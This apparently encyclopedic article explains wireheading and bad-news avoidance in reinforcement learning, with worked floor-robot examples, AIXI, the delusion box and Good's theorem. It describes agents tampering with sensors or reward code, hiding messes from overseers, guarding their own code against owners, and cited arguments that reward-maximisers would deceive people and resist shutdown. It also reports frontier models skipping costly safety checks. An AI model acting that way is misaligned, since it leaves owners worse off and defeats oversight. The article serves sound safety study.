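# Unobserved reward and the incentive to wirehead or avoid bad news

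## Reward, observation and wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise a number called the reward. Designers choose a reward that is meant to measure success at a task, such as points in a game, dirt removed from a floor or a rater's approval of an answer. The reward comes from a source such as a sensor, a piece of code or a person's judgement, and an agent that can influence that source may raise the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading. An agent may also leave the source alone but avoid looking where it would see that the task has gone badly.

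One proposed remedy is for the agent to pursue a reward it does not observe. If its goal concerns the floor itself rather than its camera's picture of the floor, covering the camera gains it nothing. How well this works depends a good deal on what "reward" and "observe" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

### States, actions and observations

The standard model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and a reward *r* follows. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues,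 2021) uses a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each step, the agent earns the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

In a plain MDP, the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only an observation *o*, which occurs with probability *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) after action *a* leads to state *s′*. One observation is rarely enough to identify the state, so a good policy uses the whole history of actions and observations. It can also use a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

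*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Such a robot might work in a two-room office, with a camera that shows only the room it is in. It has just cleaned the first room and has not looked into the second, which has been dirty half the time in the past. Its observation is a clean room, but its belief is 50 per cent that the whole office is clean and 50 per cent that the second room is dirty. Going into the second room would show the robot which is true. Putting a cloth over the camera would change what the robot observes without changing either room.

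Theorists of POMDPs commonly define reward as a function of the state. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, object that a real reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that observations can go wrong. Theorists also usually let the agent see its reward even when it sees little else; as Amodei and colleagues put it, most systems assume that reward is "directly experienced". Together, these conventions give the agent a perfect sensor, which no real agent has. For example, if the office robot lost a point for every dirty room and saw its score, it could learn about the dirt next door from the score alone.

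### Three things called reward

Suppose the designers of the office robot choose the rule "minus one for each dirty room", but the program computes the score from the camera image alone. The rule is the *reward function*, which assigns a number to a state or to a history of what has happened. If the robot is in the clean room and there is dirt next door, the rule gives minus one and the program records zero. The recorded number is the *reward signal*, which is produced by a physical or software process and may differ from what the designers intended. The robot might receive this number along with the camera image, which would make it a *visible reward*, or the number might go into a log file that only the training software reads.

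The reward signal can also change on its way to the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates this with a chess judge who issues 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the judge's number only through a sensor. If it has altered the sensor to always report 1, it can lose the game and still see 1, even though the judge issued −1.

Other authors draw the distinction differently. Everitt and colleagues contrast the intended reward with the "observed reward", which is both the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) contrasts an intended reward, which depends on the true state, with an implemented reward computed from observations. Treating the reward signal and the reward the agent sees as one thing does little harm when the question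 is whether an agent will tamper, but makes it harder to discuss proposals to keep the signal from the agent.

### What "unobserved" can mean

An unobserved reward counts towards the agent's objective or its training, but the agent does not observe it. This description fits three different arrangements, and the argument for the remedy applies differently to each.

The reward may be a fact about the world that the agent does not perceive, such as the true condition of the second room. This is a *latent reward*, which depends on the state of the world, whatever any sensor or record shows. The argument is strongest here, because altering a sensor does not alter the fact, but it requires the agent to pursue the latent reward. In Africa and Ting's model, the intended reward is latent, but the agent optimises only the implemented one, and the designers use the latent reward as their standard for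 evaluation. To make an agent pursue a latent reward, designers must give it a rule for something it cannot measure directly. Everitt and colleagues concede that latent variables are hard to specify and take a lot of computation to optimise.

A reward may go to the training algorithm but not to the policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), the policy receives a small view of a grid world and the levels of three simulated needs. The reward goes to PPO, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. Africa and Ting train language models in a similar way: the model writes an answer, and a score enters the update of its weights. The argument is much weaker here, because some process still records the signal and a fooled sensor still yields a high number. Training then strengthens whatever fooled the sensor, even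 if the policy has no input that carries the number. Training on reward also doesn't necessarily produce a *reward-maximiser*, which plans to make its reward as large as possible. A *reward-trained policy* is one that reinforcement learning has shaped, and it may or may not aim at reward.

Finally, the agent may see its reward only some of the time. Amodei and colleagues describe a version called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of occasions but is judged on all of them. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues generalized the idea as the monitored MDP, which adds a *monitor*, a process that decides whether to show the agent its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that a POMDP hides the state, while a monitored MDP may hide the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button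 turns the monitor on, with a penalty to the agent; when the monitor is off, the agent receives a blank instead of a number. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds cases in which the agent must carry a special item or work in an area with the right instruments.

An unobserved reward is different from a reward of zero. In a task with sparse rewards, the agent sees a reward at every step, and most of them happen to be zero. When the monitor is off, the agent sees no reward, but there may still be a large reward or penalty that counts toward the total. An agent that maximizes the full total, including rewards it doesn't see, therefore gains nothing merely by switching the monitor off. But it still has to learn about rewards it rarely sees, and if the reward comes from a sensor, the agent can still fool the sensor.

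### Rats, electrodes and reward signals

The term "wireheading" goes back to a laboratory accident. In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes. One electrode missed its target, and the rat that carried it kept returning to the corner of the box where the current came on. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiments that followed. According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary of the paper on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, a lever delivered a pulse of current to the rat's brain for three hours, then did nothing for thirty minutes, and the experimenters compared how much of each period the rat spent pressing it. With electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, they judged the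 reward's control over behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

The result that matters most for the analogy comes from Olds's 1956 account, reproduced in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*. The experimenters kept a rat from food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

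Retellings tend to exaggerate this. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, describe the rats as "forgetting to eat and sleep". In the records, the rats' behavior varied with the placement of the electrodes. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour at some sites, and rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued until they were physically exhausted. One of them pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same pace. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down a great deal over a full day, which Olds read as genuine satiation. The rats' preference for stimulation is not in doubt, and the review *Dopamine and Beyond* describes them pursuing it ahead of food and water.

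In the analogy to machines, the food corresponds to the task, the brain's reward circuitry to the process that produces the reward signal, and the electrode to a way of driving that process directly. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the experimenters built the lever and put it in the box, whereas the worry about capable agents is that they will find or build one themselves.

### Two forms of wireheading

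*Wireheading* means raising the reward signal by interfering with its measurement, computation or delivery instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two forms.

*Reward function tampering* means changing the rule or program that computes the reward, or overwriting the program's output. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes itself an update that makes every reward the maximum. Another example adds two tiles to the rocks-and-diamonds grid that flip whether a rock or a diamond counts as plus one or minus one. The designers want diamonds, but an ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting both to plus one and collecting everything.

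*Input tampering* changes the information the program receives about the world, but not the program itself. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the grid, an agent sticks pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The most extreme case is the "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control over everything it perceives.

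Metoyer tested a simple form of input tampering on actual learning agents. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal behind a locked door and for relieving its simulated needs, and one action reset all the needs to zero. The agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with that action available and in 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer's calculations show that solving the task still earned more reward than an agent could get by neglecting it, so the runs are evidence that an easy tampering action can derail learning, rather than that an agent will correctly work out that tampering earns the most reward.

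Some writers use "wireheading" only for reward function tampering, while Metoyer applies it to a case of input tampering. The broad definition covers both.

Wireheading does not cover an agent that exploits a badly written rule. Everitt and Hutter cite an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which found that it scored more by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets, crashing into other boats as it went, than by trying to win the race. The scoring program and its inputs worked correctly, but points were a poor measure of winning. Metoyer uses "farming" for a similar trick, in which an agent drops a key and picks it up again because every pick-up earns reward.

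Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting reward in ways the designers did not want. They argue that a bad rule needs to be rewritten, while wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. This seems right, but the boundary of wireheading is blurry. A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, and no one would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as input tampering only when it takes the relation between the world and the input outside the range the designers intended, so whether a change counts depends on the designers' assumptions as well as on what the agent did. They also accept that input tampering is one way of gaming a rule. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because an agent that pursues a latent reward under a bad rule has no reason to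 touch its sensors and will do the wrong thing even when they work properly.

### Hiding bad news

*Bad-news avoidance* is acting to avoid information that would reveal a poor outcome. It overlaps with wireheading but is not the same. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, which is also input tampering. The robot might instead keep its sensors pointed at the clean parts of the room. Everitt and Hutter list that case separately from corrupted observations because the sensors work as built. In the two-room office, the robot can avoid bad news just by staying where it is.

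All of this concerns news that the agent keeps from itself. A robot that sweeps a mess under the rug before its user comes home knows where the dirt is, but hides it from an *overseer*, the person or system whose judgement sets the reward.

An agent that blinds itself loses information it may need for its next action. Everitt and colleagues point out that this partly restrains input tampering when the agent and the reward function share observations. If their observations are separate, the restraint disappears, because the agent can spoil the overseer's view and keep its own. Hiding the score from the robot does not remove its incentive to hide dirt under the rug, since the user still sees a tidy room and gives a high mark. A latent reward that depended on the dirt itself would remove that incentive, provided the robot was pursuing that reward and not the user's mark.

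## Why an agent gains by controlling the reward it sees

Suppose a robot looks after one floor, which is wet with probability 0.4 on any given day. The robot loses 10 points if it leaves a wet floor alone, because someone may slip. It loses 1 point if it mops, which fixes the problem, and nothing if it leaves a dry floor alone. The robot sees its score on a display, which calculates it from a camera's picture. The robot can either look at the floor or cover the camera. If it covers the camera, the display shows 0.

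Suppose the robot picks whatever gives the highest expected number on the display. If it looks, it finds a wet floor four times in ten and mops, since −1 is better than −10. Otherwise it finds a dry floor and rests. The expected value of looking is therefore 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.4. The value of covering the camera is 0 whatever the robot does afterwards, so it covers the camera. Mopping then gains it nothing, and if it rests in that case, the true expected reward is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −4.

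The robot has gained 0.4 points on its display, and its owner is 3.6 points worse off than if it had looked. The size of the accident doesn't affect the robot's choice. If a wet floor meant a loss of 1,000 points, looking would still lead to mopping and a displayed −1, while covering the camera would still display 0. The robot would still cover its camera, and the true expected loss would be 400 points.

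### When tampering always wins

Africa and Ting prove a more general result for an agent that acts repeatedly. The reward in their model depends only on the agent's observation and lies between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and yields an average reward of 1 there, while honest actions yield at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. The agent discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Under these assumptions, tampering beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*, whatever the value of γ.

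The proof is short. An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. Now let the agent do one step of honest work and then whatever is best for it. The honest step brings at most *r*, and everything after it is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*.

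With *r* = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, constant tampering is worth 100. Taking one honest step first lowers that to at most 99.9, and always acting honestly is worth at most 90. The agent doesn't need to know its state, because tampering gives the same reward in every state.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, and the wet-floor example breaks one of them. On a dry floor the honest robot sees 0, the highest number its display can show, so tampering gains it nothing there. The robot covers its camera only because it doesn't know which kind of floor it has. Likewise, an agent that could do its task perfectly every time would have *r* = 1, and the gap would vanish.

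The assumption that tampering stays available forever is stronger still. Suppose the owners notice the tampering and switch the agent off after *k* steps, ending its reward. Tampering is then worth (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ), while honest work that earns *r* at every step is worth *r*/(1 − γ). Honest work is worth more if *r* is greater than 1 − γ^*k*. With the figures above, this requires the owners to act within 229 steps. The discount rate made no difference to the lemma, but it matters once tampering has a delayed penalty, because a more patient agent loses more by being switched off.

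The threat of being switched off may not keep a capable agent honest, though, because the agent might behave well only until nobody could stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere prospect of future tampering gives a reward-maximiser strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people.

The lemma is also about the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. A language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself nearly meets the lemma's assumptions, and Africa and Ting trained such models to test the prediction.

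### AIXI and reward as input

The lemma assumes that the agent has a tampering action and knows what it does. A real agent would have to learn both. Researchers usually study this using AIXI, an idealised agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its world. Hutter (2003) built AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which favours simple explanations of the data.

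In each cycle *k*, AIXI takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a visible reward *r*ₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions in one line, which in slightly shortened notation is

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The last sum runs over every computer program *q* that could be producing AIXI's inputs, given its actions. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and AIXI discards a program once its output fails to match the inputs received so far. The expression in square brackets is the sum of the rewards from now until the agent's life ends at cycle *m*. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI picks its best action, averages over the inputs that might follow, picks its best next action, and so on.

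*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but it is useful as the limiting case of an agent that pursues reward with unlimited computing power.

The problem comes from the square bracket, which contains only numbers that arrive at the agent's input. Winning a chess game matters to AIXI only because a reward of 1 tends to follow. If another action produces the same number more reliably, AIXI favours that action. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning to argue that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. Hutter was less sure. In 2012 he listed open questions about a robot with an AIXI brain.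 One was whether it would take drugs, and he answered "likely no", since death would leave it with little long-term reward. This is a form of the switching-off calculation. He also listed the possibility that the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

An agent may come to treat the reward number itself as the thing to pursue. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. An article in The Conversation explains the idea with a box that displays a number and a camera that reads the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece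 of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent works to maximise the number the camera reads.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on small runnable versions of these agents, includes a demonstration in which an agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead, and once the altering tile comes within that range, it abandons its search and goes straight there. After that it does nothing useful, because every action looks equally good. The agent could head for the tile only because its model already included what the tile does, so the demonstration shows the agent planning to use the tile but doesn't test whether it could discover the tile's effect.

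An agent that strongly believes tampering would go badly might never try it, and so never discover what it would gain. In another of Aslanides's experiments, the agent began with a strong belief that the squares around it were traps where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It lost only 1 point a step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never learned that there were no traps.

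### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask whether agents with other goals would do better. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent observes the result. The initial program leaves that output unchanged. They consider four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ in what they count as success.

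The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there once it is fairly sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r̄* the average reward the agent would get without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, while leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that a world without a box would give the maximum reward every time. The agent therefore uses the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that averages 0.5, and 91 per cent for one that averages 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

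The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. It scores a single point when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the point halves in value with each step of delay. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the real task takes 20 steps and a three-step series would count, the agent uses the box as soon as it assigns a probability above 2^(−17), or 1 in 131,072, to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it predicts its next input correctly, has the box produce monotonous inputs.

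Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, or at least does not use it constantly. It looks for observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and inputs it has written itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems optimistic, because the agent has no task except learning and would have no reason to mop a floor it already understood. Aslanides also found that two of the three knowledge-seeking designs he tried stopped exploring and became fixated on a source of random noise, which never becomes predictable.

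Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the delusion box puts a reinforcement learner in the same position as Olds and Milner's rat, because its own action raises the reward it receives. The goal-seeking agent is more instructive because it uses the box even though it has no reward signal to raise. Both agents measure success by their observations, and Hibbard proposes defining the measure on the agent's model of the world instead.

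### Avoiding a score and faking one

A reward that depends on observations can go wrong even if the agent never touches a sensor. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, imagines a perfect rater that looks at one camera image and gives it the score a wise person would give after long thought. Even this rater cannot reliably score the state of the world, because many different states produce the same image. A completely black image, for example, might be good or bad news depending on what else is happening.

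In a summary of the post, the researcher Rohin Shah gives a simple example. Designers want a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and they reward it for having blue in view. This may work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Whether the reward function is good therefore depends on what the robot can do.

Turner limits the argument to rewards based on the latest observation or the last few. It doesn't apply where the agent sees the whole state, or where people grade a whole sequence of behaviour. He has since rejected the post's premise that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. The argument still holds for an agent that plans to maximise its reward, but we can no longer infer much from it about what training on such a reward would produce.

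The robot's display shows 0 when the floor is dry, when the camera is covered, and when a photograph of a dry floor is stuck over the lens. The scoring program evaluates the photograph as if it were the real floor and returns a good score. When the camera is covered, the program has nothing to evaluate and returns its default.

Making a missing evaluation unattractive removes the incentive to avoid evaluation but not the incentive to fake it. Suppose designers add 1 point for every floor the camera sees, so that a dry floor shows 1 and a freshly mopped one shows 0. Looking now yields 0.6 on average and a covered camera still shows 0, so the robot looks. But the photograph shows 1, which is still more than honest work yields.

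Some recent evidence on avoidance in language models comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting earned nothing. In one set of 50 scenarios, every model inspected the evidence every time when doing so lost no points and created no obligations. When inspecting lost 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 per cent for o3.

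Bad news itself deterred the models much less. When evidence was free, adding a duty to fix any problem and a risk of delay or cancellation lowered o3's inspection rate to 40 per cent and Sonnet's to 90, but did not change the other two models' rates. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose again to 86 per cent. He had chosen some of the scenarios because models had inspected less in them before, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

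The models were also poor at weighing the value of an inspection. If every problem led to a failure, an inspection would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10 per cent and 105 at 70 per cent. An agent maximising its points would therefore give up 60 points to inspect at 70 per cent but not at 10 per cent. Yet across Tafveez's main benchmark, raising the probability from 10 to 70 per cent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. This looks more like imprecise estimation than a wish to avoid bad news.

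### What an agent loses by not looking

An agent that blinds itself can lose more reward through missing information than it gains by tampering. The floor robot gains 0.4 displayed points by covering its camera. Suppose the cover comes off at night, but the robot sometimes misses its charging dock while blind during the day and starts its next job with a flat battery. If it loses more than 0.4 displayed points on average this way, it does better to keep the camera clear.

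Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't avoid this loss, because they have to replace their observations with invented ones, but the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its input unchanged. The floor robot could do the same by fixing its display at 0 and keeping its view of the floor.

An agent that controls the reward it sees may still watch the world, but for threats to its code rather than for information about its task. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner that has set its reward to 1 can then lose reward only if something changes its program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own code intact. Such an agent values accurate information about anything that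 might alter its code. The floor robot would therefore watch the owner who might reset its display, but would still have no reason to mop.

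## Why an unobserved reward removes that gain

Suppose the floor robot gets a different goal and nothing else changes. The floor is wet with probability 0.4, leaving a wet floor alone loses 10 points, and mopping loses 1. The robot now tries to maximise its actual score under these rules instead of the number on its display. The actual score is a latent reward, and on many days the robot may never find out what it was.

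If the robot covers its camera, it has to choose without knowing whether the floor is wet. Resting has an expected value of −4, as before. Mopping loses 1 point whether the floor is wet or dry, so the robot mops and expects −1. If it looks, it mops only wet floors and expects −0.4. Looking therefore raises its expected reward by 0.6 points, so the robot keeps its camera clear.

Covering the camera still guarantees a 0 on the display, but the new goal doesn't refer to the display. A photograph of a dry floor works no better than a cloth, because either one leaves the robot mopping without seeing the floor, which earns −1.

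The new goal also matters when somebody else covers the camera. The display-maximising robot then has no reason to mop, and if it rests, its owner loses 4 points a day on average. The robot with the new goal mops, and its owner loses 1.

### The argument in steps

The true state of the world at step *t* is *s*ₜ, and the latent reward in that state is *r*(*s*ₜ). The state records whether the robot has just mopped, so *r* can include a penalty for mopping.

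1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of *r*(*s*₁) + *r*(*s*₂) + …, where *r* is a fixed rule and the agent works out the expectation from its own present beliefs.
2. Some actions change what the agent will observe but change nothing that *r* depends on. Covering a camera is one of them. If the agent's later actions stay the same, every term in the sum stays the same.
3. Such an action can therefore change the expected sum only by changing what the agent does later.
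4. The agent's later actions depend on its information, and the best plan with worse information cannot have a higher expected value than the best plan with better information.
5. So an action that only worsens the agent's observations never raises the expected sum. It lowers the sum whenever the lost information would have led to a better choice.

The first three steps follow almost directly from the definition of the goal. Step 4 holds because a robot with a clear camera can do anything a robot with a covered camera can do, just by ignoring the picture. If tampering would blur the picture, a robot with the sharp picture could blur it itself and then act on the result. Every plan available with the worse picture is also available with the better one, so the best plan with the better picture must be at least as good.

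Tampering brings no gain, but it does not always bring a loss. If the floor is certain to be wet, the robot will mop no matter what the camera shows, so covering the camera loses nothing. The robot is then indifferent, and a small side benefit, such as keeping dust off the lens, could lead it to cover the camera.

### Why avoiding bad news does not help

An agent that can't see its reward has to estimate it. A possible objection to the argument is that the agent could keep its estimate high by refusing to look at anything that might lower it.

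Probability theory rules this out for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the floor is wet, and let *E* be the event that the camera shows a puddle. A wet floor comes either with a picture of a puddle or without one, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

The left-hand side is the probability the robot holds now. The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities it might hold after looking, weighted by its chance of ending up with each. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this principle *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that title. A short entry of the same name lists its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

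The principle also holds for an imperfect camera. Suppose the camera shows a puddle on 90 per cent of wet floors and, because of reflections, on 20 per cent of dry ones. The robot will see a puddle with probability 0.48, and its probability of a wet floor will then rise from 0.4 to 0.75. If it sees no puddle, that probability will fall to about 0.077. The average is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077, which is 0.4, the same as before the robot looked.

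The same proof works for an estimate of reward. Suppose the robot has decided to rest today, whatever it sees, and estimates today's reward at −4. If it looks through a perfect camera, the estimate will drop by 6 points with probability 0.4 and rise by 4 points with probability 0.6. The expected drop and the expected rise are both 2.4 points, so they cancel. The robot would avoid the bad news by refusing to look, but would give up an equal expected amount of good news.

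Yudkowsky states the result for confidence in a "fixed proposition", so it applies to the robot that had decided to rest, because its plan was fixed. A robot that can still change its plan expects looking to raise its estimate from −1 to −0.4. This rise reflects a real gain, because the robot that looks avoids mopping a dry floor six days in ten, which saves 0.6 points a day on average.

### Good's theorem

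The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of step 4 in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chances from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why we should prefer to base our bets on the second figure.

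Good answered that a person who can make a free observation before choosing always expects to do at least as well by making it. The floor robot's choice is simple enough to show the proof in a table. The camera in this example is perfect, and each cell gives the probability of a picture multiplied by the reward for an action when the camera shows that picture.

| | Picture of a dry floor | Picture of a wet floor | Total |
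|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Mop | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Better action for each picture | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A blind robot has to choose a whole row, and the better row totals −1. A robot that looks can choose the better cell in each column. Its total can't be lower than that of any single row, because in every column its cell is at least as large as the one in that row. If *g*(*j*, *k*) is the cell for action *j* and observation *k*, the theorem says that

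Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*).

In general, *g*(*j*, *k*) is a sum over all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis contributes its probability, times the probability of observation *k* under that hypothesis, times the value of action *j* under that hypothesis. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the informed and uninformed values differ only in the order of summing and maximising.

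The two sides are equal when one action is best whatever the observation. The floor robot should mop whenever its probability of a wet floor is above 0.1, since it then expects to lose more than 1 point by resting. With the imperfect camera described above, a picture of a dry floor lowers the probability to 0.077, so the robot rests. Its expected reward before looking is −0.88, and looking is worth 0.12 points. A camera that missed half of all wet floors, with the same rate of false alarms, would be worth nothing, because the robot would still put the probability of a wet floor at 0.29 after a picture of a dry one and would mop anyway. Good's theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that free information does not lower expected reward.

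Skyrms also gives a geometric version. On a graph of value against *p*, the probability that the floor is wet, the value of the robot's best blind choice is a curve. It falls from 0 to −1 as *p* rises from 0 to 0.1, because the robot rests and risks a fall, and then stays at −1, because the robot mops. The value of looking through a perfect camera is a straight line from 0 at *p* = 0 to −1 at *p* = 1. The line is never below the curve, and the gap between them is the value of looking. The gap is 0.6 at *p* = 0.4 and is widest, at 0.9, when *p* = 0.1 and the robot is undecided between mopping and resting. There is no gap at either end, where the robot already knows whether the floor is wet.

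This version connects Good's theorem to the conservation of expected evidence. Looking can raise or lower the robot's probability, but the average of the possible later values equals the present one. Because the curve bends upwards, its average height at those later values is at least its height at the present value. Skyrms shows that the theorem therefore needs very little beyond conservation. Any kind of experience can change the agent's beliefs, as long as the agent expects its later probabilities to average out at its present ones.

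Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that Skyrms came across in 1986. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The theorem may have exceptions, and Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false as a general rule, but the floor robot's choice is not one of the possible exceptions.

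### A reward the agent can work out for itself

An agent with a latent reward still needs some number to guide it from day to day. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) defines one. Let *h*ₜ be the agent's history up to step *t*, meaning everything it has done and observed. Its *perceived reward* is the expected value of the latent reward given that history:

*r̂*(*h*ₜ) = E[*r*(*s*ₜ) | *h*ₜ].

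The floor robot's perceived reward is 0 if it has looked, seen a dry floor and rested, and −1 if it has seen a wet floor and mopped it. If the robot has covered the camera, its perceived reward is −1 for mopping and −4 for resting. The robot can calculate these numbers from what it knows, so nobody has to show them to it.

Kosoy points out that replacing the latent reward with the perceived one leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged. The reason is conservation again. To find the expected perceived reward at step *t*, we take the estimate for each possible history and average over the histories:

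E[*r̂*(*h*ₜ)] = Σₕ P(*h*) E[*r*(*s*ₜ) | *h*] = E[*r*(*s*ₜ)].

This holds at every step, so it also holds for the sum, with or without discounting. An agent that maximises perceived reward therefore ranks policies exactly as one that maximises latent reward does. In the floor example, the policy of looking has an average perceived reward of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, the figure we started with.

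The perceived reward also depends only on the agent's actions and observations, but it doesn't necessarily encourage tampering, because it takes into account how each observation came about. The display's program receives only a picture, so it returns 0 when the camera is covered. The perceived reward depends on the whole history, which includes the robot's act of covering the camera, and that history gives no reason to think the floor is dry. But the calculation is only as good as the agent's beliefs about its sensors, and somebody still has to supply the rule *r*.

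In the special case where every observation includes the true reward, the agent's estimate is always exact, so perceived and latent reward are equal. At the other extreme, Kosoy imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save a life in Africa. She will usually never see the result, but she can still prefer the donation she expects to save more lives, and she gains nothing by avoiding reports of how the charity is doing. However, the identity concerns only expected reward, and Kosoy shows separately that an agent may be unable to learn some hidden rewards at all.

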